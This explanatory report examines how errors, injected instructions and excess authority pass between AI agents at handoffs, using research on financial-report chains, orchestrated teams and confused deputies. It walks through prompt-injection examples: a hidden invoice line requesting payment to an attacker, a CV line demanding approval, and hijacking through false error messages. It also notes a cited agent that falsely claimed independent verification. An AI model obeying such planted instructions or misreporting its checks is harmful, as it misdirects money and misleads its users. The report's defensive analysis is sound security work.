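# How errors, injected instructions and excess authority pass between AI agents at handoffs

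## What one agent hands to another

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps toward a goal and can act through tools such as search, email or code execution. Many systems now divide a task among several agents, with one planning the work and others carrying out the parts. A handoff is the point where one agent passes its output, state or permissions to another to use. Most of what agents hand over is useful, and the team could not work without it, but it can also include a wrong figure, an attacker's instruction or a permission the recipient doesn't need, and the recipient often has no way to tell.

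OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists three core components of an agent: the model, the tools (external functions the agent can call to act) and the instructions for how it should behave. Software around the model runs it repeatedly. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a common cycle of planning, acting and observing. The model writes out a next step, the software performs it and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there.

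A model's context is all the text it has when it produces its next step. The developer's instructions, the user's request, the contents of a web page and a message from another agent all enter it as one stream. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why this is a security problem. A database engine can keep commands separate from data, so a properly written query never runs a customer's name as a command. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, and nothing in that mechanism separates instructions from data. Developers can label the data or train the model to give it less weight, but David C regards these measures as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

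### Chains and hubs

The simplest way to join agents is a chain, in which they run in a fixed order and each one's output becomes the next one's input. Reid and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary manufacturer. A forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a bar chart as 105K. A procurement agent then places rush orders for materials to match, a planning agent reorganises the factory around them, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. A human colleague might have questioned the figure, but an agent, they write, "typically accepts the flawed input uncritically". They give no measurement there to support "typically".

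The other basic layout is a hub, in which an orchestrator splits the task, assigns the parts to specialists and decides what happens next. Specialists are agents with a narrow role and their own instructions and tools. A specialist that another agent starts is a subagent. In the version that Reid and colleagues describe, the orchestrator is responsible for the whole process. It hands out sub-tasks as the work develops, merges the results, handles exceptions and tracks progress. They give the example of research pipelines with separate specialists for literature search, summarising, prototyping code and validation. They worry that the orchestrator's weaknesses affect the whole system. Specialists generally cannot see the full task, so they are poorly placed to notice if the orchestrator splits it badly or assigns a part to the wrong agent.

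In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) separate the layouts by how predictable they are. Agents that take turns in a preset order follow the same path every time. With a central orchestrator, a model picks the next agent at each step, so the path depends on what the previous agents sent back. Some systems with an orchestrator add a task ledger, a running record outside the agents that keeps the work on course. Because everything passes through the orchestrator, it is a natural place for a check, but one bad report there can also misdirect the whole team.

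### What crosses

A handoff record is the text or data that one agent passes to another. It takes several forms, most of which Anthropic documents for Claude Code, its coding agent.

A main agent passes work down to a subagent in a brief, a message that summarises the task. A Claude Code subagent ordinarily starts with a fresh context. It gets the brief and the project's standing instruction files, but not the user's conversation or the files the main agent has already read. If the user mentioned a restriction in passing and the main agent left it out of the brief, the subagent does not receive it.

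The subagent returns only a summary to the main agent. The search results, logs and file contents stay in the subagent's own context. This is meant to keep the main agent's context short, but it also means the main agent has a conclusion without the evidence for it.

Shared memory is a slower kind of handoff. A developer can give a Claude Code subagent a directory that persists between conversations. Each time the subagent starts, its instructions include the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the directory's index file, whichever comes first. Today's run may therefore receive a line that another run wrote last month, and nobody may remember how it got there.

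An agent can also hand over a whole conversation. In Claude Code, a type of subagent called a fork inherits everything said so far instead of a brief. Oracle's agent framework passes on the full message history and a record of earlier tool calls, so that the next agent does not repeat a write that the previous one has already performed, such as issuing a refund.

An agent also hands over credentials, which are easy to overlook because nobody writes them out. Unless the developer narrows its tool list, a Claude Code subagent gets most of the main agent's tools and works under the same permission settings.

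Much of what agents send each other consists of status reports, error messages, progress updates and similar information. Triedman and colleagues call this metadata, to distinguish it from data, the content an agent produces. Coordination data is a plainer name for it. In a hub, the orchestrator uses coordination data to decide what runs next. If a specialist reports that it could not open a file because the format needs converting, the orchestrator will probably call whichever agent converts files. Good systems depend on this flexibility, since files do sometimes fail to open. But it also means that a false error message can determine which agent runs next, even when the system carefully guards the answer itself. Triedman and colleagues built an attack that exploits this, which they call control-flow hijacking.

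### Passing control and calling a tool

Developers of agent software use the word "handoff" more narrowly, for a transfer of control. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* contrasts this with a pattern called agents as tools. In a handoff of this kind, a specialist takes over the conversation and writes the next reply. For example, a triage agent passes an angry customer to the refunds agent and leaves the conversation. With agents as tools, a manager calls a specialist as it would call a search function, gets a result back, and writes the reply itself. Material passes between agents in both patterns, so both involve handoffs in the broad sense.

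Agent systems differ considerably in how much information one agent passes to another. In OpenAI's *Handoffs*, a guide for programmers, the agent that takes over receives the entire conversation history by default, though the developer can add a filter to trim it. The model can also send a small structured note, such as a reason and a priority, along with the history. According to Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework, a manager that calls a specialist as a tool handles the context and may supply only the relevant part.

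Two further details of Microsoft's version of passing control matter for contamination. First, its agents broadcast their messages to every other participant, even when rules restrict which agent can take over from which. Second, the broadcast leaves out what the tools returned, so an agent that takes over has another agent's account of a database lookup but not the lookup's results.

The more efficient pattern depends on the task. LangChain's *Multi-agent* compares the patterns on small worked examples. For a single simple request, passing control takes three model calls and calling a subagent takes four, because the result has to return through the main agent. To compare three programming languages, subagents can work in parallel, each reading only its own documentation, and they use five calls and about 9,000 tokens. Passing control uses at least seven calls and more than 14,000 tokens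 for the same job. A team may therefore choose isolated subagents for their efficiency, without having considered security.

An injected instruction can still reach the main agent when a subagent works in isolation. A handoff of the whole conversation carries an instruction hidden in a web page word for word. If a subagent reads the page and reports back, its report may omit the instruction or restate it as if it came from the subagent itself. To counter the second outcome, Anthropic's Claude Code puts a header on each subagent's result stating that any instruction or claim of approval inside it carries no authority from the user. It also scans the report for text that imitates Claude Code's own messages, and flags or neutralizes what it finds without deleting anything. Anthropic says the scan does not judge whether content is malicious and does not replace limits on what a subagent can access.

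### One invoice, three ways to go wrong

An imaginary company's accounts department runs three agents in a hub. The orchestrator receives requests from staff, a document reader opens files and reports what they contain, and a payments agent can send money. An employee asks the orchestrator to pay a $1,840 invoice that has just arrived from a paper supplier.

Suppose the scan is poor and the reader misreads the invoice amount as $18,400. The orchestrator copies the figure into its brief, and the payments agent pays it. This error involves no attack, and it gets through because the record has the right kind of number in the right field and no agent after the reader sees the invoice.

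Now suppose the reader gets the amount right, but the file also contains a line, in type too small for a person to notice, asking the software processing it for an extra payment to a second supplier controlled by the attacker. This is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. The reader can't make payments itself, so the attack depends on the handoffs. The reader lists the extra payment among the invoice's terms. The orchestrator treats it as a finding from its own specialist and includes it in a brief to the payments agent, which receives what looks like a routine request from its usual source.

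The payments agent can pay any supplier on the company's books, though its part of this task is to pay one. This is excess authority, meaning access or permission beyond what the recipient's part of the task needs. The orchestrator passed it on when it started the payments agent and gave it a credential for the whole supplier list. The excess authority does no damage on its own and could go unnoticed for years, but it gives an attacker a reason to write the hidden line. If the credential had worked only for the paper supplier, the payment system would have refused the extra transfer, however convincing the request looked.

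Contamination is an error, injected instruction or excess authority that crosses a handoff and affects what the recipient does. A designer can try to stop it from crossing or stop the recipient from acting on it. If the reader may return only a supplier number, an amount and a due date, there is no field for the hidden request. The misread amount still gets through, because $18,400 is a valid amount. To catch it, the system has to intervene before the payments agent acts, for instance by comparing the figure with the purchase order and holding the payment if they disagree. A comparison like this is a boundary check, a test that the system applies to a handoff record before the next agent uses it.

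Some checks need provenance, a record of where a piece of information came from and which agents handled it. The two requests look alike by the time they reach the payments agent, but its software could use provenance to detect that the request for an extra payment began as text in a supplier's file and not with the employee. Researchers testing such defences against injected instructions usually report the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the system does what the attacker wanted.

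Security organisations already treat these as standard risks. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software vulnerabilities, included insecure communication between agents and cascading failures in its top ten for agentic applications. It described the risks as ones early adopters had already experienced. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 risks in agentic AI* describes a cascading failure as a single fault that spreads across agents, tools and workflows. Another entry in the top ten, identity and privilege abuse, covers attacks that exploit delegated trust and inherited credentials.

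### The confused deputy and least privilege

The payments agent that pays the attacker's supplier has broken no rule, because it received a request and had permission to make the payment. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this situation its name in computer security, through what Hardy calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the staff had given it a licence to write to any file in the directory, which also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user who had learned the name of the billing file gave that name to the compiler. Because the compiler held the licence, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

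The compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. Hardy blames this rather than the code that wrote the output, which was correct when it was written. The compiler was a confused deputy, a program that holds legitimate authority and ends up using it for someone who lacks that authority.

The obvious fixes are inadequate. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output into the system directory, but some users had legitimate access there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the code whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy's answer is the capability, a token that identifies a file and authorises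 writing to it. The user hands the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler holds a separate one for the statistics file. A user with no right to the billing file has no capability to hand over for it, and typing the file's name does not authorise the compiler to write to it.

Triedman and colleagues apply the confused deputy idea to agents: a specialist that has read hostile content can pass on the attacker's request, which the orchestrator then receives as the trusted output of a trusted agent. David C thinks this is worse than the original problem. A classical confused deputy can be fixed, he argues, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should plan to limit the damage rather than prevent the confusion. This is a judgement about current models, which he presents as a strong likelihood rather than a proof. Capabilities still help, because an agent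 cannot use a token it does not hold, but they help less when an agent legitimately holds several. Hardy's compiler would choose between its tokens with fixed code, whereas an agent chooses based on what it reads, which may come from the attacker.

So the number of tokens matters. The principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975, gives each component only the access its task needs. When agents delegate to other agents, the matching practice is attenuation, which means narrowing a permission each time it is delegated so that it never grows. For example, an accounts department that may pay anyone might give its orchestrator authority over only this month's invoices, and the orchestrator might authorize the payments agent to pay only the paper supplier, up to $1,840. That limit has to come from the purchase order,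 because if the orchestrator takes it from the reader's report, an amount misread as too high raises both the payment and the limit.

An agent may also be able to do more than its list of tools suggests. Anthropic's example of a restricted subagent has no tool for editing files but can still change them through the command line.

David C also cites a stricter rule, from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The document reader fits this rule well, since it reads text from a supplier and, like the supplier, cannot move the company's money. The rule is harder to apply to later agents, because the orchestrator reads the reader's report, which contains the supplier's text in another form, and the payments agent reads the orchestrator's brief. If every agent's privileges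 dropped to the supplier's, none could pay the invoice. The designers of a working system have to decide which parts of a report, such as an amount in a fixed field, an agent may process without losing privileges.

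## A wrong figure in a four-agent financial report

The misread invoice in the accounts department led to one wrong payment, which anyone could have found by comparing it with the invoice. A wrong figure is harder to find once later agents have calculated with it and written prose about it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) studied this in a chain of four agents that writes financial reports. They argue that hallucinations, which are false statements a language model produces as if they were true, change form at each handoff and so become harder to detect.

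### From a cost figure to an approved conclusion

The chain runs from a researcher to an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. The researcher extracts figures from a company's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The analyst computes ratios and year-on-year changes only from the researcher's text. The writer turns the analysis into a narrative of 300 to 500 words, and the reviewer checks the narrative for internal consistency. No agent after the researcher sees the filings, and the handoff records don't show where the information came from.

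Singh and Pawar's example is Boeing's cost of goods sold. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the researcher agent reports $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates that costs rose 8.3% from the previous year. The writer reports that Boeing "faced significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruption. The reviewer approves the report as well structured and soundly reasoned. This illustration is probably not one of their test runs, because $71.2 billion is only 12.8% too high and the experiments shifted dollar amounts by at least 15%.

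Every agent after the researcher did its job. In the example, a rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies that costs were about $65.7 billion the year before, so the true figure would have shown a fall of about 4%. The writer then gave a cause for a rise that, by those numbers, never happened. The reviewer looked for contradictions and found none, because the analyst had calculated the growth rate from the false figure.

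### How many false figures a detector could find

Singh and Pawar used FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about real filings, with answers from experts. They dropped ten questions that gave them no number to alter. For each of the other 140, they changed two or three figures in the researcher's finished text before the analyst received it, 346 figures in all. They raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

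In the first experiment, all four agents ran on GPT-4o mini, and two detectors examined the text after each stage. The first, a judge running on the larger GPT-4o, was told to flag suspicious claims but had no source to check them against. It caught 72.0% of the altered figures in the researcher's text and 50.9% in the final report. The second, a simple program that compared the numbers with reference data, caught 91.9% and 67.1%. Both detectors missed 82 of the 346 altered figures (23.7%) in the final report.

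A better judge catches more errors but still misses some. Singh and Pawar gave the researcher's text to four more models, and the share of altered figures they caught ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5. Every model did better on percentages than on dollar amounts. A profit margin that is ten points too high often looks wrong, but a reader without the filing has little reason to prefer $63 billion to $71 billion for a company of Boeing's size. Newer models would probably score higher, partly because they may have memorized the filings. Singh and Pawar don't report how many correct figures the judges flagged, so a high score could partly reflect a judge that flags too many figures.

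They take the fall from 72.0% to 50.9% as evidence that rewriting hides errors. But the agents also left out many of the altered figures, as is normal when condensing an analysis into 500 words. The detection rates are shares of all 346 figures, so a figure missing from the text generally counts as undetected. A later experiment, with the chain running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, tracked how many altered figures remained at each stage. The table shows those numbers beside the detection rates.

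| Text | Judge flags (GPT-4o mini chain) | Program flags (GPT-4o mini chain) | Still present, no checks (Gemini chain) | Still present, checks at every handoff (Gemini chain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 92.2% | 70.2% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 65.9% | 24.6% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 60.7% | 16.2% |

Well over a third of the altered figures disappeared even without any checks. If the GPT-4o mini chain dropped them at a similar rate, the judge's detection rate rose from about 74% of the altered figures present in the researcher's text to about 84% of those present in the final report. This estimate is rough because the two chains used different models and because a judge can flag a false growth rate after the cost figure behind it has been dropped. Still, the published rates can't establish that the surviving errors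 became harder for the judge to detect.

### Checks at every handoff

The Gemini experiment compared three versions of the chain. One had no checks, one had a check on the final report, and one had a boundary check at each of the three handoffs. In a boundary check, a fixed program compared the numbers with reference data and attached a note for the next agent if a number was wrong. The survival rate, Singh and Pawar's term for the share of altered figures still in the final report, was 60.7% with no checks, 58.4% with a check at the end and 16.2% with checks at every handoff. The number of reports with no altered figures rose from 26 of 140 with no checks to 96 of 140 with checks at every handoff.

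Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether it happens. Their comparison doesn't support that, because the final check ran after the last agent and nobody received its findings, so it couldn't change the report. The first two versions therefore produced their reports in the same way, and the 2.3-point difference between them is run-to-run variation. A fair test would have let the final check send the report back or hold it. Such a check would have had many errors to act on, since the program in the first experiment still flagged 67.1% of the altered figures in the final text.

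I would still expect early checks to win, for a reason that the survival rate misses.

Correcting the $71.2 billion only in the finished report leaves in place the 8.3% rise and the supply chain explanation built on it. At the first handoff, nothing depends on the figure yet, so correcting it there avoids this problem. The survival rate tracks only the altered number itself, so a report that omits the $71.2 billion but keeps the 8.3% rise counts as error-free.

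### The survival formula

Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for predicting survival in a chain of any length. If *s* is the probability that a false figure escapes the check at a given handoff, the probability that it survives the whole chain is the product of these values:

P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × s₃

Their three checks flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the altered figures, so the escape rates were 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. Multiplying these rates gives 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106, or 10.6%, but the measured survival rate was 16.2%. They attribute the gap to figures that the checks missed because an agent had rounded them or changed the units.

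But the escape rates already include those misses. The problem is multiplying the rates, which works only if each one is measured on the figures that escaped the previous checks. Singh and Pawar's rates are shares of all 346 figures, and the checks mostly flagged the same ones. The first check flagged 261 figures, and all three together flagged 266, so the second and third added only five. The other 80 figures, or 23.1%, escaped every check, which is more than twice the share the formula predicts. Fewer than 23.1% actually survived, presumably because the agents left some of the unflagged figures out of their text, as they did in the chain without checks.

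Only 24.6% of the altered figures were still in the text at the third check, which flagged about 43% of those. The same calculation gives about 78% for the first check and 74% for the second. Detection does get worse when analysis becomes prose, but by much less than in the published rates. Singh and Pawar take the 89.3% to mean that nearly nine in ten errors are beyond recovery once they are part of a narrative, but that percentage includes errors that were no longer in the text.

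They advise prioritizing the first check over the others. That check found nearly everything that any check found, but nobody tested a chain with only that check. After it had flagged 75.4% of the altered figures, 70.2% were still in the analyst's text. That share fell steeply one stage later, after the second check had flagged many of them again, so the repeated flagging may have contributed.

Some of that 70.2% may also be harmless. An analyst that writes "$63.1 billion, not $71.2 billion" repeats the false number while correcting it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) documents a related mistake, in which the model scoring a team of trip-planning agents penalised them for reporting a teammate's error.

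### What the checks had to compare with

The reference data consisted of FinanceBench's expert answers, the supporting evidence from the filings and the researcher's output before the alteration. A pipeline in actual use has no expert answers to check against, and if the researcher misread the filing, it has no correct version of the researcher's output either.

It does have the filing, and a realistic check would look the figure up there again, which is harder than matching it against a short list of right answers. Singh and Pawar's checks wrongly rejected a correct value in only one of 266 interventions, but an annual report contains hundreds of numbers, and a program searching it could easily compare a figure with the wrong one. It could also approve last year's costs under this year's label, because that number is in the filing too. The 16.2% is therefore closer to a best case than a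 forecast. There is still reason to check early, because a program can look up a cost of goods sold in the filing but not a phrase like "significant cost headwinds".

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes VERIMAP, a system that specifies requirements for each agent's output as part of the plan. This approach may suit tasks without an answer key. VERIMAP beat the next-best system by up to 9.8% on Olympiad problems and 4.05% on a hard set of programming tasks. The systems differed in more than the timing of their checks, so these results are only indirect evidence for checking early.

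Checking at every handoff also seemed to lower the reports' quality scores, which averaged 3.93 on a scale of 1 to 5, against 4.44 for the chain with a final check. Singh and Pawar attribute this to 87 of the 266 interventions, in which the next agent removed the false value without replacing it with the correct one, leaving a gap in the analysis. Their scoring rewards internal consistency and ignores accuracy, so a consistent report based on the false figure of $71.2 billion scores higher than an accurate one with a gap.

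Part of the drop is probably noise. The chain with no checks and the chain with a final check wrote their reports in the same way, yet scored 4.16 and 4.44. The chain with checks at every handoff scored 0.23 below the lower of these, which is less than the 0.28 gap between them. Singh and Pawar suggest inserting the correct value directly into the next agent's context, but did not test this.

A final check can still catch other faults. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends checking the data at each handoff and also comparing the final output with the user's original task. This comparison can reveal that an agent dropped a requirement, even if every number is right.

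### Chains that repair errors

In other experiments, later agents corrected much of what earlier ones got wrong. For *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three agents write about ten subjects, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original prompt and all the earlier answers. The researchers split every answer into individual claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims that the reference facts supported less well. From the first agent to the last, the average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 across 250 two-agent chains, and from 0.422 to 0.272 across 250 three-agent chains.

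They also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35.2% of them, weakened another 19.4% so that they were less wrong, kept 21.3% as they were and made 7.3% worse. It deleted 11.4%, and some of the improvement came from these deletions, which lower the score without correcting anything. Agents also introduced errors into some true claims and needlessly removed others, and factual accuracy in the three-agent chains fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

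Another problem with comparing chain lengths is that the extra improvement in the three-agent chains could come from Llama 3 70B rather than from the extra step. Judging by the averages, GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama wrote only the last answer in those chains. A separate test of all six possible orders helps distinguish the two explanations. Chains ending with Llama scored 0.263 and 0.271, while chains ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, so the last model matters a good deal. But GPT-5.3 averaged about 0.418 when it went first, which suggests that it also benefited from having other models' drafts. Jamshidi and colleagues also describe tests with deliberately injected errors and longer chains, but report no results for them.

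In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) measured repairs more directly, using multiple-choice questions. A planner proposes an answer, an executor works through the question with access to the planner's answer, and a critic reviews the result. All three see the question. Barrak tested eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and recorded the answer after each step. A repair occurs when an agent changes the previous agent's wrong answer to a right one, and harm occurs when it changes a right answer to a wrong one. Repair rates ranged from 1.27% for Gemini as executor to 10.01% for Claude as executor, and harm rates from 0.25% to 1.90%.

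Those repair rates look low because they appear to be shares of all answers, including the ones that were already right. The counts fit AGIEval, a set of 263 exam questions, on which the planners got 377 of 2,104 answers wrong. The rates imply that the executors repaired 101 of those errors and spoiled 11 right answers, which left 287 wrong. The critics then repaired 78 and spoiled 19, which left 228. At each step, the agents repaired about 27% of the errors they received and spoiled about 1% or less of the right answers.

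A model's repair rate also depends on which model it follows. Claude as executor sometimes followed GPT-4o, which got 40.49% of these questions wrong as planner, while Gemini as executor never followed GPT-4o and had fewer errors to repair. The repairs mostly made up for weak planners. The best chain scored 93.54% on AGIEval, answering only three more questions correctly than Gemini did alone.

### When a chain weakens an error

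Singh and Pawar's analyst cannot work out the number it needs, because the number comes from a document it cannot open. An agent in Barrak's chain can discard the answer it receives and work the question out again, and Jamshidi and colleagues' agents can do much the same from general knowledge. The analyst can only omit the number or use it. If it uses the number, it adds a growth rate and an explanation that make the error look better supported.

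In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted false information in six kinds of agent team. When it was in the input that all the agents shared, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When it reached a single agent, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. In the financial chain, the false figure enters at one handoff, but the later agents get all their information about the company through that handoff, so the error reaches all of them, as an error in a shared input would.

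Giving the analyst the filing would therefore help, but might not be enough. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had good evidence of their own and also received another agent's answer. In 297 of the 2,667 cases (11.1%) where the recipient would have been right by itself, the message led it to a wrong answer. The share was 32% in the worst combination of model and task. In 77 of the 82 reversals they examined, the recipient had adopted the sender's specific wrong answer. On one set of questions, labelling the message as unverified tool output made no detectable difference, and an explicit instruction to put the evidence first did not help either.

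Correct messages prevent some mistakes that the recipient would otherwise make, so removing messages altogether is not a solution. In Gong and colleagues' tests, telling the recipient exactly where the error was helped most. A general warning helped less, and pointing to the wrong place did not help at all. These results favour boundary checks that identify the false number, as Singh and Pawar's did, over a standing instruction to be careful.

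Agents also overlook evidence they already have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 72% of failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and that in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In 44 runs, an agent assigned to verify the work approved something wrong. A fixed program at the handoff at least makes the comparison every time, provided someone has given it the right document to compare with.

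## A misread table in a team run by a coordinator

Singh and Pawar's four agents ran in the same order whether or not a figure was false. In a team run by a coordinator, a bad record can also change which agents run and how much the job costs. An attacker can exploit this, but it also happens by accident. Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026) measured the effects of accidental errors in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* by damaging the data that such a team had extracted from files.

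The paper's opening example is a team that has to find which division of a company had the highest revenue growth. The spreadsheet has merged header cells, in which one heading spans several columns. The parser, the program that turns the file into a table, misreads them, so an analysis agent takes its figures from the wrong columns and reports growth larger than the company's total revenue. The coordinator, the paper's name for the orchestrator, then considers other interpretations of the table, has the parser try again with different settings and orders cross-checks. As a result, a three-step job takes nine steps.

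The misread table got through because it was still a valid table, with numbers where the analyst expected numbers. Mazhar and colleagues argue that a simple boundary check, such as whether the headers line up with the columns, would have rejected it before any agent used it. The example is an illustration, but after they put stray symbols into a spreadsheet's numeric cells, one of their test runs grew from three steps to nine, though the agents reached the same answer as before.

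### Comparing a clean run with a damaged one

The experiment used 32 tasks with attached files from GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions for AI assistants. The coordinator had specialists for tables, documents, images, audio, calculation, fact checking and writing the final answer. The specialists passed on their results through a shared memory.

The researchers ran the team on each task with intact data and again with one piece of the data damaged, keeping the prompts, tools and stopping rules the same. They swapped columns, changed units, blurred images or added background noise to a recording. They mostly damaged the extracted data rather than the original file, because they consider extraction errors more common than corrupted files.

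Each run produces a trace, an ordered log of events. To compare two traces, Mazhar and colleagues reduce every event to a short signature. For a routing decision, the signature records which agent the coordinator chose. For a tool call, it records the tool, the operation and whether it succeeded. Wording, timestamps and the contents of tables drop out. The edit distance (ED) is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence of signatures into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence gives the trace divergence:

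d = ED(clean, damaged) / max(length of clean, length of damaged)

It runs from 0 for identical sequences to 1 for completely different ones. Here is an invented pair:

| Event | Clean run | Damaged run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose data analyst | Choose data analyst |
| 2 | Read table: success | Read table: success |
| 3 | Choose computation agent | Choose computation agent |
| 4 | Run calculation: success | Run calculation: failure |
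| 5 | Choose synthesizer | Choose fact checker |
| 6 | Give answer | Search web: success |
| 7 | | Choose synthesizer |
| 8 | | Give answer |

Turning the clean trace into the damaged one takes one substitution (the failed calculation) and two insertions (the fact checker and the web search). The longer trace has eight events, so d = 3/8 = 0.375. The first divergence point is event 4.

If the calculation had succeeded on the wrong column, the events would have matched the clean run one for one and d would have been 0, even though the answer was wrong.

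### Detours and silent errors

Mazhar and colleagues collected 614 such pairs with GPT-5-mini, LLaMA-3.1-70B and Qwen3-235B. In their conference slides, Mazhar and colleagues sort the pairs by whether the path and the answer changed:

| | Same answer as clean run | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Similar path | 4.5% (unaffected) | 15.3% (silent corruption) |
| Different path | 40.3% (detour with recovery) | 39.9% (combined disruption) |

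In one silent case, a watermark on an image changed what the team read from it. The coordinator called the same agents and they made the same tool calls as without the watermark, but the final list of fractions was missing some entries.

In the table, the answer changed in about 77% of runs where the team kept to a similar path (15.3 out of 19.8), but in only about half of those where it took a different path. With damaged data, then, an undisturbed trace was the worse sign, probably because a detour often means that some agent ran into the problem. Every one of these runs had damaged data, so this doesn't make normal traces suspicious in general.

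Of the runs that changed path, 80.6% rerouted, meaning the coordinator chose different agents or the agents used different tools. Extra steps appeared in 37.4% and 25.3% ended early, with some runs counted more than once. Damaged tables tended to produce extra steps, while damaged audio often ended the run because nothing could continue once transcription had failed. If the first divergence comes in the first tenth of the trace, the team probably couldn't read the file properly. If it comes after about a third, the data may have looked fine until an agent calculated with it.

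Runs with silent errors had the same median token use as the clean run. Runs that took a detour but recovered used a median of 1.5 times as many tokens as the clean run, and the middle half of them used between 1.08 and 2.49 times as many. When both the path and the answer changed, runs that stopped early used a median of 0.71 times as many tokens, and those that went on longer used 2.1 times as many. Using more tokens didn't reliably help. With GPT-5-mini, watermarks doubled token use, but only 7.0% of those runs reached the clean run's answer.

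A run counted as "recovered" if its answer matched the clean run's, even if the clean run was wrong. The token figures imply that some recovered runs repeated a wrong answer. Only 16.3% of runs that used more than twice the clean run's tokens and 23.8% of those that used less than 1.2 times were correct. At least a quarter of the recovered detours, about 10% of all runs, were in the high-token group, and at least another quarter were in the low-token group. If all of these had been correct, the high-token group would have to contain at least 62% of all runs and the low-token group at least 42%, which adds up to more than 100%.

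Some of the detours may also be ordinary variation between runs. When the researchers ran 20 tasks five times each on intact data, the median divergence was 0, but about a quarter of the pairs of runs differed by 0.12 or more. The percentages also depend on the model and the team's design. GPT-5-mini took a detour and recovered in 48.6% of its runs, and LLaMA in 35.4%.

### Why common checks miss these errors

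Agent software usually monitors a run's health with guardrails that detect failed tools, limit retries, track confidence scores and cap spending. Mazhar and colleagues argue that a silent error triggers none of these guardrails, since every tool works and the cost is normal. A detour can trigger several of them while the team is successfully working around the damage, and a strict spending cap could stop the team before it recovers. Mazhar and colleagues infer this from patterns in the traces and didn't run the guardrails.

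They also did not test the header check they recommend. It would probably have caught the merged cells but not the watermark, because a list with missing entries is still a valid list. Trace divergence can't fill this gap in a working system either, because it requires a clean run for comparison, and an operator who had one would already have the clean data.

A correct answer is also weak evidence. If the same division comes first in both the right column and the wrong one, the team names the right division, but the bad table stays in shared memory, where the next question may depend on it. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) reports cases in which a database query ran without trouble and checking only the answer did not reveal that the computation was invalid. Its validator checks the query itself for faults such as a missing filter or a wrong grouping. In an example from *Where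 Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), an agent found the right essay title but falsely claimed to have independently verified every condition in the question. An agent that received that report would have good reason to skip its own checks.

Agents may notice an error without removing it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs. Agents detected a problem in about a third of them but never removed the faulty state. If the same happened with the misread table, the coordinator's extra steps would work around the bad version without deleting it.

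Checking only visible actions has a similar weakness within a single agent. *AgentDiff* (2026) compared rewrites that affected a task's meaning with changes to its presentation, using 1,800 runs of a 14-billion-parameter model. The meaning-related rewrites left the agent's first action unchanged, so a monitor that checked only that action would have found nothing unusual. But from the second step on, the agent's reasoning drifted further from the original.

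### What the orchestrator leaves out of a brief

An orchestrator's briefs can also be faulty. *PerspectiveGap* (2026), by Sun, Ren and colleagues, tests whether models can work out what each specialist needs to know. The benchmark has 110 scenarios, each with two to six roles and 7 to 13 fragments of information in shuffled order. The model has to give each role everything it needs for its job and nothing else. In one format, the model lists the fragments for each role, and in the other it writes the briefs.

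One scenario describes a team that solves mathematical optimization problems. A theorist and a coder each have a reviewer, and a dispatcher alternates between the two pairs. The dispatcher needs only the rule for dispatching. The other four need the background to the problem, but only the reviewers should get the scoring rule. Each scenario also includes a distractor, such as advice on formatting prompts, which may help the model write the briefs but is useless to the specialists.

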